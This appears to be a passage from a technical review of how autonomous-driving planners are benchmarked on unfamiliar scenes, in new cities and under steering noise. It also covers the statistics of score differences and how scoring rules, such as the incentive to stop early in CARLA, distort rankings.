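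Whether an obstacle is unfamiliar also depends on the model's earlier training. A large pretrained model may have seen thousands of photographs of deer on roads, and Fail2Drive's rules allow this because nobody can trace everything in such training data. For these models, the gap measures whether they can apply what they know to driving in CARLA.

### Later models on the same routes

Researchers have since tested stronger models on Fail2Drive. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected the results in June, along with those for its own system, also called BLUE. The system adds to SimLingo a small network that determines at each moment whether the model should describe the scene in writing before acting or act directly.

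| Model | Bench2Drive DS | Familiar SR (%) | Unfamiliar SR (%) | Change in SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 89.1 | 75.7 | 62.7 | −17.2% |
| BevAD | 88.1 | 83.3 | 68.7 | −17.6% |
| BLUE | 90.6 | 84.0 | 59.0 | −29.8% |
| TFv6 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 70.7 | −24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 96.3 | 95.0 | 75.0 | −21.1% |

BLUE improved SimLingo's Success Rate by about 4 points on both versions of the routes, which left its relative gap almost unchanged. BevAD scored slightly lower than BLUE on Bench2Drive but completed almost 10 points more of the unfamiliar routes.

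BridgeDrive does much better on unfamiliar routes than any of the original seven models. It trails the rule-based expert by only 2 points on familiar routes, but by 20 on unfamiliar ones. Its relative gap is about the same as TransFuser++'s, so most of its improvement seems to come from better driving overall, not less sensitivity to change.

Across the 12 learned models in the two tables, the rank correlation between familiar and unfamiliar Success Rates is about 0.81, so models that drive better in familiar situations usually drive better in unfamiliar ones. But the two best and three worst models hold the same places in both rankings and account for all of that agreement. Among the seven in between, with familiar Success Rates of 71% to 85%, the correlation is about 0.04. A developer choosing between planners of similar ability would have learned almost nothing from their familiar results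 about how they perform in unfamiliar situations.

#### Improving a system on the test routes

ROSE-Drive shows why the rule against training on the benchmark matters. It leaves a driving model unchanged and adds a program that can take control of steering or speed for tasks such as passing an obstacle or merging. AI coding agents revise the program after studying records of earlier drives.

Huang and colleagues ran the system on Fail2Drive before revising it based on the benchmark's routes. SimLingo's Success Rate, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar routes, rose from 67.2% to 80.0%. It reached 92.0% after they revised the program using drives on Fail2Drive, so about half of the total gain came before these revisions. The system also gave SimLingo lidar data that the original model doesn't use, so some of the first gain may come from better sensing.

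The 92.0% isn't comparable with the results of models that had never encountered the test situations. The revisions changed no network's weights, but they did adapt the program to the routes. Huang and colleagues also report results on routes they had left out of development, where the Driving Score of another model, AutoMoT, rose from 79.5 to 91.8. That is better evidence than a score that includes the development routes, but new routes with the same types of obstacle test generalisation less well than types the developers had never worked on.

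## How are planners tested on new cities and disturbed steering?

Fail2Drive edits scenes on invented streets. To test planners on real streets, researchers use nuPlan, which starts its simulations from recorded drives. They then change the scenes, the traffic or how the car responds to commands.

### How nuPlan scores a drive

nuPlan's closed-loop score combines eight measures, each between 0 and 1. With the weights that Karnchanachari and colleagues chose, the formula is:

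$$\text{score} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DA}\cdot\text{DD}\cdot\text{MP}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{P}+4\,\text{SL}+2\,\text{C}}{16}$$

The factors in front of the fraction penalise at-fault collisions (NC), leaving the road (DA), driving against traffic (DD) and failing to make progress (MP). MP is 1 if the car covers at least 20% of the human driver's distance and 0 otherwise. The fraction is a weighted average of scores for time to collision (TTC), progress along the route compared with the human driver's (P), keeping to the speed limit (SL), and comfort (C).

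Suppose the human driver covered 100 metres in 15 seconds, and a planner spends most of that time waiting behind a delivery van. If the planner's car covers 25 metres and does everything else perfectly, it scores (5 + 1.25 + 4 + 2)/16, or about 77 on a scale of 0 to 100. If it covers 15 metres, it scores 0, the same as for a serious crash. A low average can therefore come from driving dangerously or from making too little progress.

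Researchers usually report one score with replayed traffic and another with reactive traffic. In reactive traffic, cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), but pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded motion. The usual test set is Val14, the 1,118 scenes on which Dauner and colleagues compared their planners.

### Rare situations added to recorded scenes

PDM-Closed scores 92 on Val14 without ever changing lanes, which suggests that most of the scenes need little more than lane following. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, first looked for harder scenes within Val14. PDM-Closed scored below 60 in 51 scenes, but in 28 of these the simulation was at fault, for example because it started the car too close to an obstacle or a simulated car ran a red light. In another 13, the planner made basic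 mistakes, such as getting stuck at a stop line. Only the remaining ten involved collisions with pedestrians or at merges, and the simulated road users' limited reactions contributed to those too.

The team therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 edited nuPlan scenes, with ten for each of eight types. In five types, the ego vehicle meets roadworks, an accident, pedestrians crossing at places such as bus stops, a parked car that it can steer around, or a parked car that it can pass only by using the oncoming lane. The pedestrians start walking when the ego vehicle approaches, so it always has a chance to react. The other three types change the ego vehicle's route so that it must change lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic. Some of the surrounding cars brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while others react only once it has merged completely.

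The scoring also changed. A car that gets stuck in front of an obstacle scores 0. The weighted average includes the share of required lane changes that the car completes. The penalty for wrong-way driving doesn't apply where the car has to use the oncoming lane.

All the learned planners were trained only on ordinary nuPlan scenes. The last column gives the share of lane-change scenes in which the car reached the correct lane.

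| Planner | Method | Val14 | interPlan | Reached the correct lane (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 30 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 30 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 33 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 | 40 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 | 0 |
| IDM with lane changes | Rules | 75 | 31 | 52 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 | 0 |

PDM-Closed had the best total of these planners even though it never reached the correct lane. It still scored 62 on the lane-change scenes because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. The version of IDM that can change lanes reached the correct lane in about half of the scenes but caused some collisions, and its total was no higher than plain IDM's.

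Hallgarten and colleagues also let a language model choose a manoeuvre, such as merging left or waiting, once a second and used PDM-Closed to carry it out. The smaller of two Llama models scored 53, the best result in the paper. The larger one scored 48 and GPT-3.5 scored 40. The planner often switched between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck. With ten scenes per type, a single scene can move that type's score by 10 points, so the order of the three language models is weak evidence of which one is best.

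interPlan measures missing abilities as well as unfamiliarity. PDM-Closed has no training data to depart from, and it fails to change lanes because its designers never gave it that ability. Val14 is also a weak control, since its scenes differ from interPlan's in more than the edits. Scores on the unedited versions of the same 80 scenes would isolate the edits better.

Other researchers can create scenes with interPlan's configuration files. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses them to build InterPlan-LongTail, a set of rare but recoverable situations, and reports results on it separately from official interPlan scores.

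### Traffic that learns from recordings

Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that IDM traffic may give an IDM-based planner an unfair advantage, because the other cars follow nearly the same formula. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead controls those cars with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from corrupted examples and can then turn random noise into realistic movements. The simulator updates the model's input ten times a second, so the cars can respond to the ego vehicle by slowing down, changing lanes or steering around it.

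A formula ranks the surrounding road users by their distance from the ego vehicle, relative speed and difference in heading. The diffusion model controls those with the highest ranks, and the others replay their recorded motion.

Peng and colleagues ran the same planners in both kinds of traffic, on a random set of nuPlan scenes and on a harder set. "Human path" means that the simulator followed the human driver's recorded path.

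| Planner | Random, IDM | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| RasterModel | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| PlanTF | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Human path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

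Diffusion Planner and PlanTF, two imitation-trained planners, moved ahead of both PDM planners on the hard scenes when tested with the learned traffic. PDM-Closed stayed in first place on the random scenes. Most learned planners' scores rose, but RasterModel's fell slightly on both sets.

Peng and colleagues conclude that nuPlan-R is a fairer test. Its traffic resembles the recordings more closely than IDM's does, for example in how much time cars leave before a possible collision. But the benchmark may favour imitation-trained planners, just as IDM traffic favours IDM, because its traffic model learned from the same kind of human driving as these planners and part of its traffic is a replay. The human path's score could have risen because the traffic was more considerate or just because it stayed closer to the recording.

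*Driving is a Game* (2025) uses three traffic modes: replay, IDM, and a different learned model called SMART. SMART generates traffic much as a language model generates text, by predicting the next small movement. If a planner does well in all three, its score is less likely to depend on one traffic model.

### New cities recorded from the air

The nuPlan data come from four cities, so researchers can train a planner on one city and test it on the others. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a version of Urban Driver only on Las Vegas. Its closed-loop score in replayed traffic was 57 in Las Vegas, 49 in Boston, 39 in Pittsburgh and 23 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. Part of the drop may come from harder scenes in the other cities, and the test had no planner trained on all four cities for comparison.

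Shift & Drift (July 2026) tests planners trained only on nuPlan's data in cities outside that dataset. For its first track, Canevaro and colleagues converted drone recordings of traffic into 1,182 nuPlan scenes: 490 from Sindelfingen, 206 from Stuttgart, 205 from Munich, 101 from Berlin and 180 from San Francisco. These scenes contain many more pedestrians and cyclists than Val14, and some take place in car parks or pedestrian areas.

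A drone's view matters because a planner rarely stays on the recorded path. For example, a test car waiting behind a parked lorry might not detect a pedestrian standing in front of the lorry. If a planner later drives around the lorry in simulation, it passes through the place where the pedestrian stood, and the simulator records no collision because the pedestrian isn't in the data. A drone would have recorded the pedestrian, so the simulated street is complete wherever the planner drives.

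The recordings have no ego vehicle, so one is selected automatically. Each recording is cut into overlapping 18-second windows. Any car in a window qualifies if it moves faster than 1 metre per second at some point and its bounding box never overlaps another road user's. The first three seconds are the planner's history and the other 15 are the test. One window can produce several scenes with different ego vehicles, so the 1,182 scenes are not all independent.

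A second program then replayed the human path in each scene and discarded the scene if the path caused a collision, left the road or made too little progress. A person checked the remaining scenes. Because of this filtering, the human path has no at-fault collisions in replayed traffic.

The table shows the results in replayed traffic. "Enough progress" is the share of scenes in which the car drove at least 20% as far as the human driver.

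| Planner | Method | Val14 | New cities | Munich only | Enough progress (%) | No at-fault collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.84 | 48.07 | 57.02 | 66.7 | 89.3 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 29.24 | 52.4 | 86.0 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 45.57 | 52.7 | 89.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 21.50 | 63.3 | 78.9 |
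| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 72.57 | 57.59 | 91.4 | 89.3 |
| Human path | None | 96.39 | 90.71 | 90.00 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

Every planner's score fell, and most lost more points by standing still than by crashing. PDM-Closed scored 0 in a third of the new scenes because it hardly moved. In the scenes where it made enough progress, it averaged about 72, compared with about 79 for CaRL, so most of the 24.5-point gap between them comes from the scenes where PDM-Closed hardly moved.

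CaRL and PDM-Closed caused at-fault collisions in the same number of scenes, but CaRL covered 83% of the human driver's distance compared with 50% for PDM-Closed, so it had fewer collisions for the distance it drove. Diffusion Planner was the clearest case of dangerous driving, with at-fault collisions in about 21% of scenes. It did worst in Munich, which Canevaro and colleagues attribute to complex situations with pedestrians. Those pedestrians are replayed from recordings and can't react to the car. Hallgarten and colleagues had already found that replayed pedestrians can cause odd collisions when a planner leaves the recorded path.

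The averages also depend heavily on Sindelfingen, which supplies 41% of the scenes. CaRL scored 74 there and PDM-Closed 27, but the two scored almost the same in Munich. Without Sindelfingen, CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed would shrink from 24.5 points to about 9.

Foreign driving customs can't explain the whole drop. San Francisco is an American city, like three of nuPlan's four cities, yet PlanTF scored only 40 there and Diffusion Planner 37. Crowding and new street layouts may be responsible. The conversion may be too, since the converted maps and paths could differ from nuPlan's in ways that lower a planner's score. Drone recordings of a street in Boston or Las Vegas, converted in the same way, would show how much the change of data source affects scores.

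### What the looser limits allow

Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several of nuPlan's limits for the new cities. Under the default limits, the human path's score fell from about 90 to 65 in those cities. They argue that people drive safely with smaller margins on crowded European streets, so the default limits penalise reasonable driving.

| Limit | nuPlan default | New cities |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
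| Distance outside the mapped road | 0.3 m | 3.0 m |
| Wrong-way travel before any penalty | 2 m | 4 m |
| Wrong-way travel that sets the score to 0 | 6 m | 10 m |
| Hardest comfortable braking | 4.05 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |

The limit had to change, because a test that fails a quarter of ordinary human driving would be of little use to developers. But 3 metres is almost the width of a lane, so a car can go far off the road without losing points. In replayed traffic, the planners all scored above 97% for staying on the road in the new cities, but the loose limit makes this weak evidence that they did. An inaccurate map could also make a human driver appear to leave the road, and a looser limit would hide the map error without correcting it.

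The drops from Val14 compare scores under two different sets of limits. The scores in the new cities would have been the same or lower under the default limits, so the published drops are probably too small.

The ranking might also change under the default limits. CaRL drove the wrong way more than PDM-Closed did, sometimes using the opposite lane to pass parked cars or avoid pedestrians, so the relaxed direction rule may have helped it more. Canevaro and colleagues give a score under the default limits only for the human path. CaRL would still have its advantage in progress, because the 20% rule is the same in both versions.

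### Why PLUTO improved when traffic reacted

The same scenes gave different results when the other cars followed IDM instead of replaying their motion.

| Planner | Val14, replayed | Val14, reactive | New cities, replayed | New cities, reactive | Enough progress in new cities, reactive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 48.07 | 49.95 | 67.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 76.95 | 34.00 | 49.44 | 75.2 |
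| PLUTO | 92.88 | 92.06 | 36.74 | 63.03 | 82.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.80 | 37.49 | 49.39 | 90.1 |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 93.12 | 72.57 | 70.27 | 93.2 |

PLUTO's score rose by 26 points, but it was no better at avoiding at-fault collisions, with none in 89% of scenes in both modes. The share of scenes in which it made enough progress rose from 53% to 83%. About 60% of the 26-point gain came from Sindelfingen, where its score rose from 12 to 50.

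PLUTO uses a learned planner to propose paths and a set of rules to check them. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that IDM cars leave larger gaps than the recorded drivers did, and that these gaps help the rules compensate for the learned planner's weaknesses. A safety check would let the car move more often if other cars left more room.

This can't be the full explanation, because PDM-Closed scores its paths with similar rules and gained only 2 points, while PlanTF gained 15 points without such rules. Another possibility is that the imitation-trained planners hesitate in unfamiliar places. Replayed cars never make way for a car that has hesitated, whereas reactive cars brake once it is in front of them. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

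On Val14, reactive traffic lowered the scores of PlanTF and Diffusion Planner by about 7 points each, but in the new cities it raised them by 15 and 12 points. The effect of a traffic model therefore depends on the scenes as well as the planner. CaRL leads the next-best planner by 24.5 points in replayed traffic, but it leads PLUTO by 7 in reactive traffic, where PLUTO scores slightly higher in Berlin and San Francisco.

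### Adding noise to the controls

The second track leaves the scenes unchanged, but at every step the simulator adds an error to the acceleration command and another to the steering command, which sets how fast the steering angle changes. Canevaro and colleagues use this as a standard stress test and don't claim that it reproduces the faults of any particular vehicle.

In one version, the simulator draws the error at each step independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. At the highest of three levels, *σ* is 0.3 radians (about 17°) per second for steering and 1.5 metres per second squared for acceleration.

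In the other version, each error depends on the previous one. This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk that a steady pull draws back towards zero:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \theta x_k\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\varepsilon_k$$

Here *x<sub>k</sub>* is the error at step *k*, Δ*t* is the length of a step and *ε<sub>k</sub>* is a new random number drawn from the standard normal distribution at each step. The constant *θ* is 2 per second, so an error shrinks by about 63% in half a second if no new noise is added. The process imitates lasting disturbances, such as a crosswind or misaligned wheels.

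Correlated errors are harder to handle because, unlike independent ones, they don't soon cancel out. Both versions use the same values of *σ*, but if the simulator takes ten steps a second, the correlated error is typically about half as large as the independent one at any moment. If nothing corrected the steering, though, the correlated errors would eventually turn the wheels about 1.6 times as far off course.

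The table gives the scores at the highest noise level in replayed traffic, averaged over three random seeds.

| Planner | Val14, no noise | Val14, independent | Val14, correlated | New cities, no noise | New cities, independent | New cities, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 76.46 | 70.45 | 48.07 | 41.37 | 40.93 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 51.97 | 42.69 | 34.00 | 29.23 | 23.07 |
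| PLUTO | 92.88 | 67.87 | 63.39 | 36.74 | 30.66 | 29.77 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 63.40 | 52.90 | 37.49 | 32.97 | 30.03 |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 88.40 | 87.08 | 72.57 | 69.57 | 68.63 |

On Val14, correlated noise lowered PlanTF's score by 42 points and CaRL's by only 7. PDM-Closed lost 22 points, fewer than any planner with an imitation-trained part. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed near the centre.

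In Canevaro and colleagues' tests, noise lowered scores further in the new cities, but by less than on Val14. PDM-Closed lost 7 points instead of 22, and each of the other planners also lost a smaller share of its score. They write, however, that noise makes the problem of unfamiliar cities worse in a way that isn't simply additive. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that a scene that already scores 0 can't get worse. The looser limits may be another, since a car that drifts 2 metres off the road fails on Val14 but not in the new cities.

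### Is reinforcement learning the reason CaRL did better?

CaRL learned by driving in simulation. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, based its reward on a single quantity, the share of the route that the car completes at each step:

$$r_t = \text{RC}_t\prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

RC<sub>*t*</sub> is the progress during step *t*, and each *p<sub>t,i</sub>* is a factor below 1 if the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the drive, so the car earns no further reward. *T* is an extra penalty for some of these infractions. On nuPlan, the team added a small reward for every step without a major infraction, because the simulation continues after the car has finished its route.

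CaRL's reward trains the car to keep moving and avoid collisions, and nuPlan's score measures much the same things. This may explain part of CaRL's advantage in the new cities, where most planners lost points by standing still. An imitation-trained planner gets no such reward, so it may wait if the closest match to an unfamiliar scene in its training data is a car waiting in a queue.

PDM-Closed lost almost half of its score in the new cities, even though it chooses its paths with a formula close to nuPlan's score. But it follows lane centres and can't overtake through the oncoming lane, so its result doesn't show how a more flexible planner with the same goal would have done.

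The noise test has another confounder, the controller. Most nuPlan planners output a path for a separate controller to follow, but CaRL outputs acceleration and steering commands itself, so it learned to control the car during training. Jaeger and colleagues argue that the usual combination of path and controller can lower a planner's score, and they found that even the human path scored differently with different controllers. CaRL may therefore resist noise partly because it has no separate controller, and an imitation-trained planner could also be built without one.

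The planners also differ in their input and amount of training. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner receive the map and road users as lists of elements, whereas CaRL receives an overhead image, which may be less sensitive to how a converted map divides a road into pieces. CaRL's main nuPlan version trained on 500 million simulated steps, and a later version trained on a billion. The Val14 scores for CaRL in Shift & Drift match those of the later version.

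CaRL is the only planner in Shift & Drift trained with reinforcement learning, so the benchmark can't separate these explanations, as Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge. Jaeger and colleagues had not tested CaRL in new towns.

GIGAFLOW provides some independent evidence that reinforcement-learning planners can transfer to new streets. It trained by controlling every vehicle in a fast simulator with CARLA's maps. Jaeger and colleagues report that it scored 93.8 on Val14 in reactive traffic, slightly above CaRL's 93.1, although it had trained in a different simulator on different maps. However, users have to tune its driving style before a test, and Val14 is easy enough for plain IDM to score 77.

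Running GIGAFLOW on Shift & Drift would show whether another planner trained by reinforcement learning also performs well there. Training CaRL's network twice, once by reinforcement and once by imitation, with the same overhead images and the same direct control of the car, would test the training method more directly.

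## How large must a difference in scores be to mean anything?

Every benchmark score comes from a limited number of drives. On Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes, the four stronger original models had success rates from 55.0% to 61.1%. Their order could easily have been different if the team had chosen 100 other routes of the same kind.

### The margin of error on a success rate

Suppose a planner would pass a share *p* of all routes of some kind. Its success rate on *n* of them, drawn at random, has a standard error of:

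$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.61\times 0.39}{100}}\approx 0.049$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the measured rate, so 61% on 100 routes is compatible with a true rate from 51% to 71%. All four models' scores fall inside that range.

Both rates in a comparison are uncertain. For rates of 61% and 55%, the standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 5.0²), or about 7 points, which is more than the 6-point difference. If each planner drove its own random set of routes, each would need more than 500 routes for a 6-point lead to reach two standard errors.

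The evidence that these models do worse on unfamiliar routes is much stronger than the evidence for which model handles the change best. TransFuser++ fell by 17 points from familiar to unfamiliar routes, with a standard error of about 6, and the drops of the other three models also exceed two standard errors, although Gerstenecker and colleagues print no intervals in their main table.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested planners in CARLA on a road where two parked cars leave a gap of varying width. TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs in which the gap was too narrow, so the formula would give a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which the paper uses when every run ends the same way, would be 76% to 100%.

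### Why three runs of a route are not three routes

Researchers often drive each route several times with different seeds, the starting numbers for the simulator's random choices. Three seeds on 100 routes make 300 drives, and putting 300 into the formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points. That is too small, because a planner that fails a route once will probably fail it again. With *m* runs on each of *n* routes, the number of independent drives they are worth is:

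$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same route. If *ρ* is 0.7 (an invented value), the 300 drives give as much information as 125 independent ones. The standard error is then 4.4 points, so tripling the number of drives has barely narrowed the confidence interval.

Extra runs help show whether one planner would beat another again on the same routes, but a claim about robustness concerns roads outside the benchmark. For that claim, even a sample size of 100 may be too high, because Fail2Drive's routes contain only 17 types of change. For predicting performance on a new type, the effective sample size is closer to 17 than to 100.

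Repeating an evaluation with different seeds also misses differences between trained copies of a planner. Bulat and colleagues tested three checkpoints (saved networks) of PlanT 2.0. One stopped at gaps that were too narrow in 3 of its 12 runs, and the other two never stopped. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) accounted for such differences by training each version of TransFuser++ three times. When they stopped weighting speed classes in training, its Driving Score on 400 short routes rose from 82 to 85, with a standard deviation between copies of 1 point or less. The repeated training makes this 3-point gain more convincing than many larger gains measured on a single network.

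### Comparing planners route by route

Planners in a benchmark normally drive the same routes, so their results can be paired by route. McNemar's test compares two planners using only the routes where exactly one succeeds. If the planners were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each of these routes.

In the table, all counts are invented. Planner A always passes 61 of 100 routes and planner B always passes 55.

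| | Little disagreement | Some disagreement | Much disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 55 | 53 | 40 |
| Only A passes | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Only B passes | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Both fail | 39 | 37 | 24 |
| *p*-value | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.41 |

The *p*-value is the probability that two equally good planners would produce a split at least this uneven. For a split of six routes to none, it is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, which is below the conventional limit of 0.05. A test that ignores the pairing gives about 0.39 in every column. So a 6-point lead can be fairly good evidence or almost none, and readers need the result for each route, not just the two totals, to tell which.

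A bootstrap over routes works for scores that aren't pass or fail, such as the Driving Score, and for routes run with several seeds. For each route, a program averages each planner's score over the seeds and takes the difference. It then draws 100 routes at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of those averages is the 95% confidence interval. Because each route's runs are averaged first, extra seeds aren't counted as extra routes.

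Suppose each planner's scores vary between routes with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the two planners' scores have a correlation of 0.8 (these values are also invented). The route-by-route differences then have a standard deviation of 19 points, so the standard error over 100 routes is 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 for an unpaired comparison. A 5-point lead would be distinguishable from noise only in the paired analysis.

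A bootstrap interval reflects only the variation in what is resampled. Bulat and colleagues resample runs within fixed sets of scenes, so their intervals cover the simulator's randomness but not the choice of scenes.

### Why identical runs differ

Bulat and colleagues also repeated one drive five times with the same seed, twice from the same command. They got two different outcomes, with Driving Scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine produced different results.

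Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, found that collisions make CARLA less repeatable. They ran scenes with cars and pedestrians many times and measured how far each road user strayed from its average path. The largest deviation was 59 centimetres. Deviations stayed within 1 centimetre, the most they would accept for testing, only when the computer used no more than 75% of its capacity and the run ended at the first collision.

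Game engines are designed to prioritize smooth play over repeatability. They may split work across several processors, which can finish in a different order on each run. Because computers round numbers, the order of calculations can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding gives identical results when the order stays the same, so the varying order is the real cause of the differences. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) adds that CARLA doesn't record how many vehicles and pedestrians it successfully places, so two runs with the same settings may not have had the same traffic.

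It is less clear how much this moves a benchmark average. A 21-point change on one route shifts the average over Bench2Drive's 220 routes by about 0.1 points. If every route's score varied independently from run to run with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented value), the average's standard deviation would be about 1.3 points. The average could vary more if something like an overloaded computer affected many routes at once. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022) reports a Driving Score of 16.8 ± 4.6 for one model and warns that nobody can reproduce a CARLA result completely.

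Zimmerlin and colleagues submitted identical systems to CARLA's public Leaderboard and got scores more than 1 point apart, while the best score in their comparison was 6.9. They also report that filtering out half of the training data raised their score from 5.2 to 5.6, a gain much smaller than the gap between identical systems.

More runs would help, but CARLA tends to run slower than real time. Bulat and colleagues needed about 220 hours on one graphics processor to test seven planners on seven sets of scenes.

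### The same models under two protocols

Bench2Drive's penalty for slow driving lowers Hydra-NeXt's Driving Score by 8 points, but the effect differs between models. The scores with the penalty, and Hydra-NeXt's score without it, come from a collection by Wang and colleagues. The other models' scores without the penalty come from a table by Zimmerlin and colleagues.

| Model | Stricter rules | Looser rules | Difference |
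|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 23.6 | 40.7 | 17.1 |
| UniAD | 37.7 | 45.8 | 8.1 |
| VAD | 39.4 | 42.4 | 2.9 |
| ThinkTwice | 39.9 | 62.4 | 22.6 |
| DriveAdapter | 42.9 | 64.2 | 21.3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.9 | 73.9 | 8.0 |

ThinkTwice leads VAD by half a point under the stricter rules and by 20 points under the looser ones, and the order of UniAD and VAD reverses. Other revisions to the benchmark between the two sets of results may explain some of these changes. A paper that compares its own score from one set with a rival's from the other can report a 20-point lead even if the two systems drive equally well.

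Smaller rules affect scores too. Jia and colleagues give a route 0 if the simulator crashes on it, which lowers the overall score by up to 0.45 points per crash, whereas CARLA's Leaderboard can run the route again. Looser limits, like those Canevaro and colleagues set for new cities in nuPlan, also change scores even when the driving is the same.

### When it pays to stop, and when it pays to crash

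CARLA's organisers replaced multiplied penalties because competitors were stopping early on purpose. Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out the best place to stop. Suppose infractions occur at a steady rate, so that each kilometre multiplies the score by *I*. After a fraction *x* of a route of *L* kilometres, the expected score is roughly:

$$\text{DS}(x)\approx 100\,x\,I^{\,xL}\qquad\text{with its maximum at}\qquad x^*=-\frac{1}{L\ln I}$$

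They estimated *I* at 0.43 and *L* at 10.3 for their own model, so the best stopping point is 11.5% of the way along the route, or 1.2 kilometres. That distance is −1/ln *I* kilometres regardless of the route's length. Routes of 150 metres, like Bench2Drive's, end long before any reasonable planner's best stopping point.

When the team made the car stop after 1.5 kilometres, its Driving Score on CARLA's long validation routes rose from 0.96 to 5.10, although the planner had not become any better at driving. The share of the route distance it completed fell from 69% to 11%.

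They proposed multiplying route completion by a penalty based on infractions per kilometre, so that the score keeps rising with distance. Under CARLA's replacement formula, the score also keeps rising if infractions come at a steady rate, but there is still an incentive to stop before a known hazard. A car that stops after covering 90% of its route cleanly scores 90. If it continues to the end but hits a vehicle, its score falls to 100/1.7, or about 59.

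If the hazard comes early in the route, a planner can instead score higher by crashing than by stopping. In Bulat and colleagues' test with the road completely closed, the planner TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive pushed past the parked cars and scored 54.5. SimLingo never stopped at a blocked gap and averaged 52.2 there, while the planners that always stopped averaged 38 to 41. Crashing doesn't always raise the score, since BridgeDrive averaged only 36.1 over all its blocked runs. But under either formula, a planner that finishes the route with one vehicle collision scores about 60, more than a planner that correctly stops anywhere in the first half.

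### What one average hides

Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy, which is the average of how often a planner passes without contact when it has enough room or time and how often it stops when it doesn't. TFv6 scores 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26, although their Driving Scores on the same scenes are close, at 75.5 and 71.8. A planner that never stopped would score 0.50 if it avoided contact whenever the road was passable.

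This measure is also an average, taken over three equally weighted sets of scenes. Two of the sets involve the same left turn across oncoming traffic, so waiting for traffic counts twice as much as stopping for parked cars.

Changing how routes are weighted can reverse a ranking. UniAD has a higher Success Rate than VAD when averaged over Bench2Drive's routes (16.4% against 15.0%), but a lower one when averaged over the benchmark's five skills (15.6% against 18.1%). Giving way has 10 routes and merging has 80, so one giving-way route affects the skill average as much as eight merging routes. VAD passed two giving-way routes and UniAD passed one, and that one-route difference accounts for 2 of the 2.5 percentage points between their skill averages.

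Rare failures barely lower an average score, even if they are severe. A planner that hits a pedestrian on two of the 220 routes and drives perfectly otherwise scores about 99.5. Under the stricter rules, a planner that drives too slowly once on each of four routes, and otherwise perfectly, scores slightly less. The score also doesn't depend on how hard a collision was. BridgeDrive pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres. Near misses don't affect the score either. In another of Bulat and colleagues' tests, three planners made 42 clean passes of a barrier, 15 of them with less clearance than the 13 centimetres allowed for a wing mirror.

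If a planner hits no pedestrians on the 220 routes, that is only weak evidence that it rarely hits them, because routes of 150 metres add up to just 33 kilometres. When no events occur in *d* kilometres, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is about 3/*d*. For 33 kilometres, that limit is about one collision every 11 kilometres.

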